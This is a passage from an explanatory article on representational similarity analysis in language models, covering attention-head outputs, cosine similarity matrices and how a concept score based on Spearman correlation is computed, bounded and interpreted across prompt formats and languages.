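# Representational similarity analysis in language models: testing whether a concept is encoded the same way across prompt formats and languages

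## Activations, prompt formats and the question of a shared concept

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for finding which inputs put a neural network or a brain into similar internal states. A researcher presents many inputs, records the internal activity each one produces, and measures the similarity of every pair of recordings. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, adopted the method from neuroscience.

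Representational similarity analysis has recently been used to study concepts in large language models. A model can give the opposite of a word when prompted with an English question, a French question or a multiple-choice quiz. Its answers alone do not show whether it has one internal encoding of "opposite" or a separate one for each kind of prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined the internal activations of four models to find out, using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Anyone can download these models' weights, so researchers can record what happens inside them. Most of the evidence on this question comes from these two families, both from 2024, and it is unclear how far it applies to newer models.

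### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama 3 vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, including 28,000 to support languages other than English. Many non-English words still take more than one token. For example, in Llama 3.1 70B the French word *salé* (salty) starts with the token *sa*. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 study, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson counted a multi-token answer as correct if the model predicted its first token.

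For each token the model looks up a starting vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 8,192 in the version with 70 billion. This is the beginning of the residual stream, the running state at each token position. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Every layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which reworks the state at each position on its own. Neither overwrites the residual stream. Each adds a vector to it:

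h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ,j) is the output of head j in that layer, J is the number of heads and m(ℓ) is the output of the MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands the formula back to the first layer, which gives the residual stream at any depth as the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly changes how much weight each term gets. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every next token.

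Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed this view of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Because the terms of a sum can be separated, a researcher can examine the single term a(ℓ,j) to see what one head contributed on one prompt. A component's activation is the list of numbers it produces while the model processes an input. For a head, the activation of interest is the vector it adds to the sum.

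### What one attention head adds

Heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues split the work into three steps. The head computes a value vector from the residual stream at each position, mixes these value vectors in some proportion, and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix. At the last token T of a prompt that comes to

a = W_O (A₁v₁ + A₂v₂ + … + A_T v_T), where v_t = W_V x_t

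and x_t is the residual stream at token t, as the head receives it. The proportions A₁ to A_T are positive and sum to 1. To set them, the head computes a query from the last token and a key from every token, and the tokens whose keys best match the query get the most weight. The matrices stay fixed once training ends, so a difference between a head's outputs on two prompts always goes back to a difference in the residual stream.

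In a prompt that lists five pairs of opposites and then a sixth word, one attention head might put most of its weight on the five answers and add a vector that later layers can use to produce the sixth word's opposite. Another head might put all its weight on punctuation.

Researchers usually record head outputs at the last token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives the reason: no position can draw on later ones, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from that position. But if a head encodes the relation earlier, say at the answer to the third example, and adds nothing useful at the last token, the recording misses it.

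There are a lot of heads to record. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 in each of its 32 layers, which makes 1,024, and the 70B model has 64 in each of 80, or 5,120. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, a follow-up from the same group, scored all 5,120. Each head works through a narrow channel, only 128 numbers wide in both models. As Elhage and colleagues point out, two heads can therefore easily write into completely separate parts of the residual stream. A comparison between the outputs of different heads would reveal little for that reason, and the searches compare each head's output on one prompt with the same head's output on another. (Heads in Llama 3 are also a little less independent than in the 2021 account. In the 70B model, groups of eight share their keys and values and differ only in their queries and output matrices.)

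### One relation in three formats

The prompts in the Amsterdam group's word-relation studies list solved examples and leave the last one open. They contain no instruction, such as to give the opposite, so the model has to infer the task from the examples, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. The examples share a relational concept, which is a relation between two words such as antonym or singular to plural. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. By that definition a concept must be reusable, so the prompts have to vary the context while keeping the relation the same.

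Opiełka and colleagues print two of their antonym prompts in full. The open-ended English prompt has five solved examples: *resistant* and *susceptible*, *classify* and *disorganize*, *posterior* and *anterior*, *goofy* and *serious*, *stationary* and *moving*. It ends with *hairy*, followed by an answer label and a colon. The model should continue with a word such as *smooth* or *bald*.

The French prompt also has five solved pairs, with words translated by DeepL. A pair might be *chaud* and *froid* (hot and cold), and the right continuation is a French word.

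The multiple-choice prompt is in English and has three solved questions instead of five, to save computation because the text is longer. Each question gives a word and four options, (a) to (d). For *unveil*, the options are *optional*, *mild*, *con* and *conceal*, and the answer is (d). For the last question, the word is *minute* and the options are *conservative*, *hour*, *retail* and *awake*. The prompt ends after an opening bracket, and the model should produce the letter b next.

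| | Open-ended, English | Open-ended, French | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the two words | opposite | opposite | opposite |
| Solved examples | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Language of the words | English | French | English |
| Correct continuation | a word | a word | a letter |
| Answer already in the prompt | no | no | yes |

The relation is the same in every prompt. The English and French prompts differ in little except language, but the open-ended and multiple-choice prompts differ in layout, number of examples, kind of answer, and whether the model has to come up with the answer or only find it. The researchers also record at a different token in each of these two formats, a colon in one and a bracket in the other. If a head's output differs between the two formats, we can't tell from that alone which change caused it. The 2026 study includes a variant in which the model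 answers a multiple-choice question with the word itself, which removes the difference in the kind of answer.

The wrong options are randomly chosen answers to other antonym pairs, so most are unrelated to the question word. When the question word is *minute*, *hour* is the only related option. A model could in principle answer many of these questions by word association, without using the relation "opposite", so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it has encoded the relation.

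The form of a prompt also affects how well models do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for the antonyms of the same set of words using several prompts. The prompts gave either examples or an instruction, and the wording and number of examples varied. Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four.

### Directions and cosine similarity

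A vector of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper, with a length and a direction. Nobody can draw a vector of 8,192 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

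Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, and was (3, 4) on the English antonym prompt, (6, 8) on the French one and (4, −3) on the multiple-choice one. The lengths of these vectors are 5, 10 and 5. For English and French, the dot product is 18 + 32 = 50, and dividing it by 5 × 10 gives a cosine of 1. For English and multiple choice, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. The output would point in the same direction for both languages, although the French one is twice as long, and in an unrelated direction for the multiple-choice prompt.

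Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their lengths. This makes sense under the linear representation hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes in detail. On this view, a model encodes a property as a direction, and the distance along that direction reflects how strongly the input evokes the property. The hypothesis has a good deal of support but is unproven, and if a model encoded a concept in a more complicated way, cosine similarity could fail to detect it.

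Two arbitrary directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 between two activations already means that they have something in common, though what they share may be of no interest. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports two cosines for the summed output of 32 heads in a vision-language model. The cosine was 0.95 between one image under two languages and 0.50 between two images under one language, so the vector's direction changed little with the language and much more with the image. The 0.95 would be hard to interpret without the 0.50 for comparison.

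### "Antonym" or "antonym in multiple-choice form"

The same kind of comparison applies to the three antonym prompts. A head may represent "antonym" in a single form, in which case its outputs should point in nearly the same direction on all three prompts. Or it may represent what Opiełka and colleagues call "antonym in MC format", where MC stands for multiple choice. The output of such a head may still separate antonyms from synonyms within the quiz, but it points in a different direction when the same relation appears as an open question. A model has thousands of heads, so it can contain both kinds.

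Prompt format can affect both probes and steering vectors. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from activations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. The probe misclassified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when another model had rewritten them in the layout of a benchmark. That rate fell to 7.2% after training on data in which the layout no longer revealed the label. Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to change what a model does. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built these vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they often pointed in different directions.

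Matching outputs on the three antonym prompts would still not show that a head encodes antonymy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* illustrates the general problem with a component of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its response to the bridge shows sensitivity, but a component for bridges or for famous landmarks would respond too. Only a weaker response to other landmarks shows that it is specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. Similarly, a head with one direction for all three antonym prompts might encode only "a list of word pairs". The test also needs prompts for synonyms, plurals and other relations in the same three formats. A similarity matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of prompts, can hold all the comparisons.

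## Similarity matrices: comparing activations across inputs

The method of comparing similarity matrices comes from neuroscience. A brain scanner measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, an electrode records single neurons, and a computer model of vision has artificial units. Voxels, neurons and units can all respond to the same photograph, but nobody knows which voxel corresponds to which neuron or unit, so researchers can't compare the recordings number by number. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities instead. Each system's table has one entry for every pair of inputs, showing how much the system's responses to the two inputs differ. Because the inputs are the same for every system, the tables have the same rows and columns, and a researcher can correlate them.

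The review *Examining Similarity Structure* describes one precursor of this idea. Edelman and colleagues mapped object categories by the similarity of the voxel patterns each evoked in human visual cortex. The map closely resembled one based on people's judgements of which objects were alike.

In an influential early use of RSA, Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared humans and monkeys. *Representational maps in the brain* recounts that they showed both species pictures of animate and inanimate objects and recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, a web page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, explains how they scored each picture. They correlated the 91 dissimilarities between that picture and all the others in humans with the same 91 in monkeys, so they did not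 have to match human voxels to monkey neurons. The picture's inconsistency was (1 − r)², where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.01 and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25.

### One head, four prompts

To build a similarity matrix for an attention head, a researcher runs N prompts through the model and records the head's output vector at the last token of each prompt. The entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity between the vectors for prompts i and j. Opiełka and colleagues compute one such matrix for every head. The diagonal holds only ones, since each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper half. That leaves N(N − 1)/2 entries to compute, or 6 for four prompts. A dissimilarity matrix holds 1 minus the cosine instead.

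Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, and the four prompts cover two concepts (antonym and plural), each in two formats (open-ended and multiple-choice). If the outputs for the two antonym prompts are (1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3), their dot product is 1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Their lengths are 1.005 and 0.949, so their cosine similarity is 0.98. The other entries in the matrix are computed the same way.

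| Prompt and head output | Antonym, open | Antonym, choice | Plural, open | Plural, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open (1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Antonym, choice (0.9, 0.3) | 0.98 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Plural, open (0.1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Plural, choice (0.3, 0.9) | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |

Both same-concept pairs have a similarity of 0.98, although their formats differ. Pairs with different concepts reach at most 0.60, so this head groups the prompts by concept. Format still has some effect, because antonym and plural are more similar in multiple-choice form (0.60) than in open form (0.20). A head that grouped the prompts by format would have its high values for these two same-format pairs.

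### What the matrix leaves out

Swapping the two numbers in all four vectors, or rotating all four by the same angle, changes none of the cosines. So a researcher can't tell from the matrix which direction stands for "antonym", or which of the head's numbers carries it. This is an advantage when comparing systems. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, notes that researchers usually treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary, and that most measures therefore ignore it. Systems of different widths can also be compared, because a hundred prompts give a 100 × 100 matrix whether the vectors have 4,096 numbers or 8,192.

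Searches for concept heads compare each head's activations only with its own activations on other prompts. The hypothesis that a head encodes a concept predicts which pairs of prompts should produce similar activations, but not the individual activation values. A similarity matrix lets researchers test this prediction because it contains the measured similarity for each pair of prompts.

### Choices that change the result

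Cosine is one of several possible measures. Another is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that rotating all the vectors together changes neither measure, that scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change cosine, and that shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change Euclidean distance.

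Choosing Euclidean distance over cosine similarity can reverse a finding. In the four-prompt example, both measures put the same-concept pairs closest together, at a Euclidean distance of 0.22. If the head instead produced the same directions with three times the length on multiple-choice prompts, the cosines would not change, but the distance between the two antonym prompts would grow to 1.88. The two open prompts would remain 1.27 apart, so by Euclidean distance antonym-open would be closer to plural-open than to antonym-choice. Which measure is better depends on whether length matters to the question.

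A third option is correlation, which subtracts each vector's mean from its entries and then takes the cosine. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, explains that correlation distance ignores scaling but is sensitive to a shift of the origin, while Euclidean distance is unaffected by such a shift, which helps when the baseline is poorly measured. The example has only two numbers per vector, so correlation is always 1, −1 or undefined, and the example can't show much about it. If a head's numbers average close to zero, correlation and cosine give nearly the same matrix.

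A few large numbers can dominate cosine. Multiplying the first number of every vector in the example by ten raises the cosine between antonym-open and plural-choice from 0.41 to 0.96, above the 0.88 for the two plural prompts, and the grouping by concept disappears. Cosine is sensitive to this kind of stretching, but the survey reports an argument that a measure should ignore it, because a following linear layer could undo it without changing the network's behaviour.

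A large number that is the same on every prompt does less damage. If each vector had a 5 as a third entry, all the cosines would lie between 0.97 and 1. Their order would stay the same, but the head would seem to respond almost identically to every prompt. One remedy is to subtract the average of all the vectors before taking cosines. In the example, this removes the 5 and also changes the remaining values. Same-concept pairs then have cosines of 0.99, and all other pairs have cosines of about −0.99. The negative sign means only that the two concepts lie on opposite sides of the average, which would change with a different selection of prompts.

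Cosine similarity can also depend on where in the attention head the researcher records activations. Pinier and colleagues record the head's 128 numbers before the output matrix W_O maps them into the residual stream. W_O can stretch some directions more than others, so the cosines before and after it can differ.

Averaging activations over prompts that share a concept removes the effect of the particular example words. Neuroscientists usually average repeated trials to reduce measurement noise, but a language model gives essentially the same activation each time it runs the same prompt. Suppose a head's outputs are (1, 2) and (1, −2) on two antonym prompts and (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) on two plural prompts, where the second number depends on the example words. The two antonym prompts have a cosine of −0.6, while an antonym prompt and a plural prompt with the same second number have a cosine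 of 0.6, so the similarity between individual prompts mostly reflects the example words. The averages are (1, 0) for antonym and (−1, 0) for plural, which separates the concepts perfectly.

In part of their analysis, Pinier and colleagues compromise by scaling each output to length 1, averaging the outputs for each abstract pattern, and taking dot products of the averages without rescaling them. Each dot product equals the mean cosine over all pairs of single prompts. For antonym against plural, it would be −0.2 here, whereas the ordinary cosine of the averages is −1. They compute their concept scores from the single prompts.

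### Matching a matrix to a hypothesis

A researcher can compare a finished similarity matrix with an idealised one that represents a hypothesis about which pairs of inputs should be similar. The simplest idealised matrix has ones for pairs that share an attribute and zeros for the rest. It is better to test two hypotheses than one, because a matrix can match the concept hypothesis moderately well and a rival much better. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained language models on toy languages and built one idealised matrix from the inputs' hidden meaning classes and another from the output labels. It then tracked how well the models' last-layer representations matched each one during training.

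Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also considered two rival hypotheses in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B sequences of random tokens, so word associations could not help it. Each sequence followed either an ABA rule, where the third token repeats the first, or an ABB rule, where it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

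The researchers first located the important heads by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the answer changes. They found three groups of heads and proposed that those in early layers turn tokens into abstract roles ("A" or "B"), those in middle layers predict the next role, and those in later layers look up the token that fills it.

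They used RSA to check what each group's output represents, which required separating role from token. Suppose an unfinished example contains the words *lamp* and *river*. After *lamp river*, the ABA rule gives *lamp* and the ABB rule gives *river*. After *river lamp*, ABA gives *river* and ABB gives *lamp*. The four prompts therefore cover every combination of role and answer. If a head encodes the role, its outputs should be similar for the two ABA prompts, even though the answers differ. If it encodes the token, its outputs should be similar for the two prompts with the answer *lamp*, even though the rules differ.

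Yang, Campbell and colleagues did this with 40 sets of tokens. For each group, they averaged the similarity matrices of the ten heads with the largest effects in the patching experiment, giving more weight to heads with larger effects. The matrices for the early and middle groups mainly showed the pattern for roles, and the matrix for the late group showed the pattern for tokens. But the early and middle matrices also had faint diagonal bands, which the token hypothesis predicts. The outputs of these heads kept some information about which token was involved, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

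The match is judged by eye from pictures of the matrices, and averaging over ten heads could hide one that behaves differently. Recording at the last token would also have missed the early heads, which act at the third token of each example.

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) made 36 images, one for each combination of six colours and six shapes. They ran each image twice, once with a question about the object's shape and once with a question about its colour. The question came before the image, so attention heads could carry information from it to the image positions. At every layer, they averaged the activations at the positions covering the object and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of the 36 images.

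Thirty-six images make 630 pairs. The objects share a shape in 90 pairs, a colour in another 90, and neither in the other 450. Song and colleagues correlated the similarity matrices with a same-shape matrix and a same-colour matrix. The same-shape matrix fitted better under both questions, but when the question was about colour, its fit fell and the fit of the same-colour matrix rose.

They also subtracted one question's similarity matrix from the other's to cancel similarities between the images that don't depend on the question. Under the shape question, images with different shapes became less similar in layers 16, 19 and 22, while images with the same shape stayed about as similar or became more so. The colour question had a weaker effect of this kind, visible by layers 25 and 28. A similarity matrix therefore describes a component under particular prompts. Changing one word in the question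 changed the matrix for the same 36 images, and changing the prompt format could have a similar effect on word relations.

### Matching two matrices to each other

RSA was originally used to compare two measured matrices, and neuroscientists still use it this way to test AI models against brains. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compares AI models' encodings of image captions and image features with people's brain responses. For each participant and model layer, it correlates the model's dissimilarity matrix with the participant's by rank, so only the order of the entries matters. It shuffles the stimulus labels 1,000 times to estimate how large a correlation could arise by chance. It also estimates a noise ceiling, the best match to expect given how much the participants differ from one another, because a correlation of 0.3 is good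 if the ceiling is 0.35 but poor if it is 0.9.

*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison within a language model. Each prompt lists four words from one category, such as sports or birds, and the model has to infer the category. The words come from a dataset in which people named members of 117 categories. The researchers tested five small open-weight models from the Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 families.

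To isolate the list's contribution, they recorded the residual stream at the fourth word and subtracted the residual stream recorded when the model processed that word alone. They then subtracted the average of these differences over many lists, because part of the change comes from the word's position. The resulting vector represents how the other three words shifted the model's state. The first similarity matrix compares these shifts across categories.

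To build the second matrix, Lepori and colleagues computed a reference vector for each category. They averaged the model's input token embeddings over the words in the category and subtracted the average for words outside it. These reference vectors come from the bottom of the model, while the shifts come from a middle layer, where the same direction may represent something else. A cosine between a reference vector and a shift would therefore be hard to interpret, but the two matrices can be compared.

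The rank correlation between the matrices was 0.42 for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and it was statistically significant at every layer tested. So categories with similar reference vectors also tended to produce similar shifts after only four words, though the match was far from complete. Word order probably explains some of the gap. When the researchers shuffled the words in a list, the average cosine between the old shift and the new one was at most about 0.6. In a separate check, lists from the same category produced more similar shifts than lists from different categories, even when they shared no words.

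All these prompts were plain word lists, so the result does not cover other formats. Correlating a matrix from open-ended prompts with one from multiple-choice prompts would not test whether a head encodes a concept the same way in both formats, because the comparison ignores rotation. Suppose a head's output has four numbers. On open-ended prompts, it is (1, 0, 0, 0) for antonym and (0, 1, 0, 0) for plural. On multiple-choice prompts, it is (0, 0, 1, 0) for antonym and (0, 0, 0, 1) for plural. The two concepts have a cosine of 0 within each format, so the two matrices are identical. But the antonym outputs from the two formats also have a cosine of 0, so the head encodes antonym differently in each. A single matrix with prompts from both formats shows this difference because it includes the cosine between those two outputs. Opiełka and colleagues put all the formats into one matrix in their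 head searches.

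## The concept score: how it is computed and how to read it

To search thousands of heads for ones that group prompts by concept, researchers need a single number per head. Opiełka and colleagues get it by correlating each head's similarity matrix with a design matrix, which is an idealised matrix of ones and zeros. In their concept design matrix, the entry for two prompts is 1 if both illustrate the same relation, such as antonym, and 0 otherwise, whatever their formats. The correlation between the two matrices is the head's concept score:

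concept score = ρ(cosine similarities, design entries), over all pairs i > j

The pairs with i > j form the lower triangle of the matrix, which contains each pair of prompts once. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists after each value is replaced by its rank within its list. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would occupy. Only the order of the cosines matters, so a head whose cosines all lie between 0.97 and 1 can still have a high score.

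### The score for four prompts

The earlier example with two concepts and two formats has six pairs:

| Pair | Cosine | Rank | Design entry | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, plural open | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym open, plural choice | 0.41 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym choice, plural open | 0.41 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym choice, plural choice | 0.60 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 0.98 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
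| Plural open, plural choice | 0.98 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

The ranks in both columns average 3.5. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from 3.5 and adding up the products gives 12. The squared deviations add up to 16.5 for the cosines and 12 for the design entries. The score is therefore 12 / √(16.5 × 12), or about 0.85.

This head separates the concepts perfectly, since both same-concept pairs are more similar than any different-concept pair. Its score is still below 1 because the four different-concept pairs are tied at 0 in the design matrix, while their cosines range from 0.20 to 0.60. To score 1, the head would have to give all four the same cosine.

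### The highest score a head can reach

A perfect head makes every same-concept pair more similar than every different-concept pair. Even a perfect head scores below 1, because two cosines in a real model are almost never exactly equal. Its score depends only on p, the share of pairs that have the same concept. If there are M pairs, the same-concept pairs take the top pM ranks, and their average rank is exactly M/2 higher than the average rank of the rest.

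The correlation between a ranking and a yes-or-no attribute is the gap between the two average ranks, multiplied by √(p(1−p)) and divided by the standard deviation of the ranks. For a large number of untied values, that standard deviation is about M/√12. So the ceiling is

(M/2) × √(p(1−p)) / (M/√12) = √(3p(1−p))

It is highest, at 0.87, when half of the pairs have the same concept, and it falls as such pairs become rarer.

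Opiełka and colleagues used 7 concepts, 3 formats and 50 prompts for each combination. The ceilings given here are calculated by applying the formula to that design and are not their results. The 1,050 prompts make 550,725 pairs. Each concept has 150 prompts and therefore 11,175 same-concept pairs, or 78,225 across all seven concepts. So p is 0.142 and the ceiling is 0.605, which means a concept score of 0.5 is 83% of the maximum.

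The researchers also scored heads against a question-type matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of prompts that are both open-ended, in any language, or both multiple-choice. More than half of all pairs (305,725) share a question type, so p is 0.555 and the ceiling is 0.86. The two scores are therefore not on the same scale, and a head that scored 0.5 on both would be much nearer the ceiling for concept than for question type.

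Dividing a score by its ceiling puts it on a common scale, and the result is easy to interpret. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen same-concept pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-concept pair. Then

score / ceiling = 2A − 1

For a concept score of 0.5, A is 0.91. For a question-type score of 0.5, the corresponding probability is only 0.79.

*Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) similarly warns that when counts include many zeros, the correlation may be misleading unless one also knows its highest and lowest possible values.

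### Other ways of handling ties

Ties cause a different problem when neuroscientists test several hypotheses against the same brain data. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) simulated brain data from a known dissimilarity matrix. When they used Spearman's correlation, two simpler matrices, which only sorted the stimuli into categories, fitted the data significantly better than the true matrix did. When they used Kendall's τa, another rank correlation, the true matrix fitted best.

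To compute τa, one checks for every pair of entries whether both matrices put them in the same order. τa is the share of pairs on which the matrices agree minus the share on which they disagree, and ties count as neither. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, which compares objects by appearance and by meaning, uses τa for this reason. Because τa is slow to compute, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) recommend a faster alternative, ρa, in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. ρa is the average Spearman correlation one would get by breaking all ties at random.

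Neither τa nor ρa brings the ceiling closer to 1. For τa, *Fast computation of latent correlations* (2020) derives a maximum of about 2p(1−p) when one variable is binary and the other continuous. For ρa, a calculation like the one for Spearman gives a maximum of 3p(1−p).

| Design matrix | Share of ones, p | Spearman ceiling | ρa ceiling | τa ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 0.142 | 0.605 | 0.366 | 0.244 |
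| Same question type | 0.555 | 0.861 | 0.741 | 0.494 |

If no cosines are tied, all three measures rank the heads in the same order in a search for concept heads, because each measure equals (2A − 1) times its own ceiling. The choice of measure matters when researchers compare scores for different design matrices.

### Partial credit for format-specific heads

A head can have a fair concept score without encoding any concept the same way across formats. Suppose a head encodes "antonym" in one direction on English open-ended prompts, in an unrelated direction on French ones and in a third on multiple-choice ones, and likewise for the other six concepts. Its outputs are then most similar for pairs of prompts that match in both concept and format. These 25,725 pairs are about a third of the 78,225 same-concept pairs. Suppose also that all other pairs are ranked in random order.

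Let q be the share of all pairs that match in both concept and format. A randomly chosen same-concept pair belongs to this group with probability q/p, and then it is more similar than any different-concept pair. Otherwise, it is more similar only half the time. So

A = q/p + (1 − q/p)/2, and therefore 2A − 1 = q/p

The head's concept score is q/p times the ceiling. In this design q/p is 0.33, so the score is 0.20. A head that encoded every concept the same way in all three formats, but weakly, could also score 0.20.

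The score also depends on where pairs with the same format but different concepts fall in the ranking. The format-specific head scores 0.06 if these pairs all rank above the cross-format pairs, and 0.33 if they all rank below. The latter could happen if the seven concepts pointed away from one another within each format, giving negative cosines, while outputs from different formats were at right angles, giving cosines of zero.

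A head that shares its encoding between English and French, but not with multiple choice, can score even higher, up to 0.48 under the most favourable ordering. So in this design, only a concept score above about 0.48 is enough by itself to conclude that a head shares something between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

Using more formats reduces the partial credit, because with F formats of equal size, q/p is roughly 1/F. Pinier and colleagues tested eight abstract patterns instead of word relations. They used three alphabets (English words, German words and symbols) and two response formats, with 25 prompts for each combination. The ceiling in that design is 0.57, and a head that shared nothing across the six kinds of prompt would score about 0.09 if the other pairs were in random order. Pinier and colleagues caution that a high concept score does not prove format invariance.

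The score can also be too low for a head that encodes a concept consistently across formats. If a head encodes only "antonym", perfectly and identically in every format, and all its other pairs are in random order, it scores a seventh of the ceiling, or 0.09, which is less than half the score of the format-specific head. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their search favours heads that encode all the concepts at once, and suggest scoring each concept separately to find heads that encode only some of them. A head that adds a large format component to a shared concept code can also score low.

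### Scoring only pairs in different formats

The simplest way to remove the partial credit is to leave out all pairs with the same format. Exactly a seventh of the remaining 367,500 pairs have the same concept, so the ceiling hardly changes (0.606). The format-specific head now scores about 0, because its similarities across formats are unrelated to concept. In the four-prompt example, the four remaining pairs have cosines of 0.98, 0.98, 0.41 and 0.41. The score is 1, since the cosines now have the same ties as the design matrix.

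Computing a separate score for each combination of formats is better still: English with French, English with multiple choice, and French with multiple choice. English and French open-ended prompts may produce similar outputs regardless of the concept, so mixing them with the other pairs would make the ranking less clear. Separate scores also show which formats share an encoding. A head that encodes the concept the same way in English and French, but differently in multiple choice, would have one high score and two near 0.

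In part of their analysis, Pinier and colleagues use another measure, the correlation between a head's similarity matrix for multiple-choice prompts and its matrix for open-ended prompts. They report an average of 0.40 over 73 concept heads in Llama 3.1 70B. Both matrices contain measured cosines, so the tied values in a design matrix don't lower this average. But differences between prompts with the same pattern probably lower it, because the prompts were sampled separately for each format and match only in their pattern.

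Correlating two matrices ignores rotation, so the format-specific head could score very high on this measure. If a head scored high on it but 0 on cross-format pairs, that would suggest it relates the concepts to one another in the same way in both formats but encodes them in directions that differ between formats.

### Separating concept from other attributes

A control matrix marks pairs that share some attribute other than concept. Opiełka and colleagues use question type as a control, and Pinier and colleagues use response format and alphabet. When every concept appears equally often in every format, the concept and question-type matrices are almost uncorrelated (−0.002 for the 1,050 prompts). A head that responds only to question type would therefore have a concept score near 0.

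Other attributes, such as word class, are harder to separate from concept. All the present–past prompts contain verbs, and all the singular–plural prompts contain nouns. A head that responded to word class would represent the present–past prompts similarly in every format, so leaving out same-format pairs would not remove this effect.

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, show how an irrelevant similarity can favour one hypothesis over another. They simulated noise-only recordings for four stimuli, with a slight correlation (0.15) between the noise for neighbouring stimuli. One hypothesis grouped stimulus 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither was true, but the first fitted better in 76.8% of simulations because it grouped neighbours. Language models have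 almost no measurement noise, but words shared between prompts could have a similar effect.

Partial correlation can remove the influence of a control matrix. If s stands for the similarities, c for the concept matrix and k for the control matrix, the partial correlation between s and c is

(r_sc − r_sk × r_ck) / √((1 − r_sk²)(1 − r_ck²))

where each r is a rank correlation. Suppose a head has a concept score of 0.20 and a question-type score of 0.70. Since r_ck is close to 0, controlling for question type raises the concept score to 0.28. Some of the variation in the cosines came from question type, and concept accounts for a larger part of what is left.

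Controlling for question type does not remove the partial credit for format-specific heads. Removing it requires a control matrix that marks the pairs that match in both concept and format. The format-specific head with a concept score of 0.20 correlates at 0.37 with this matrix, which correlates at 0.54 with the concept matrix. The product of these correlations is 0.20, the same as the head's concept score, so the partial correlation is 0.

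Partial correlation can't separate attributes that always occur together. To tell "present to past" apart from "verbs", researchers would need prompts that show other relations between verbs.

### Could the score be due to chance?

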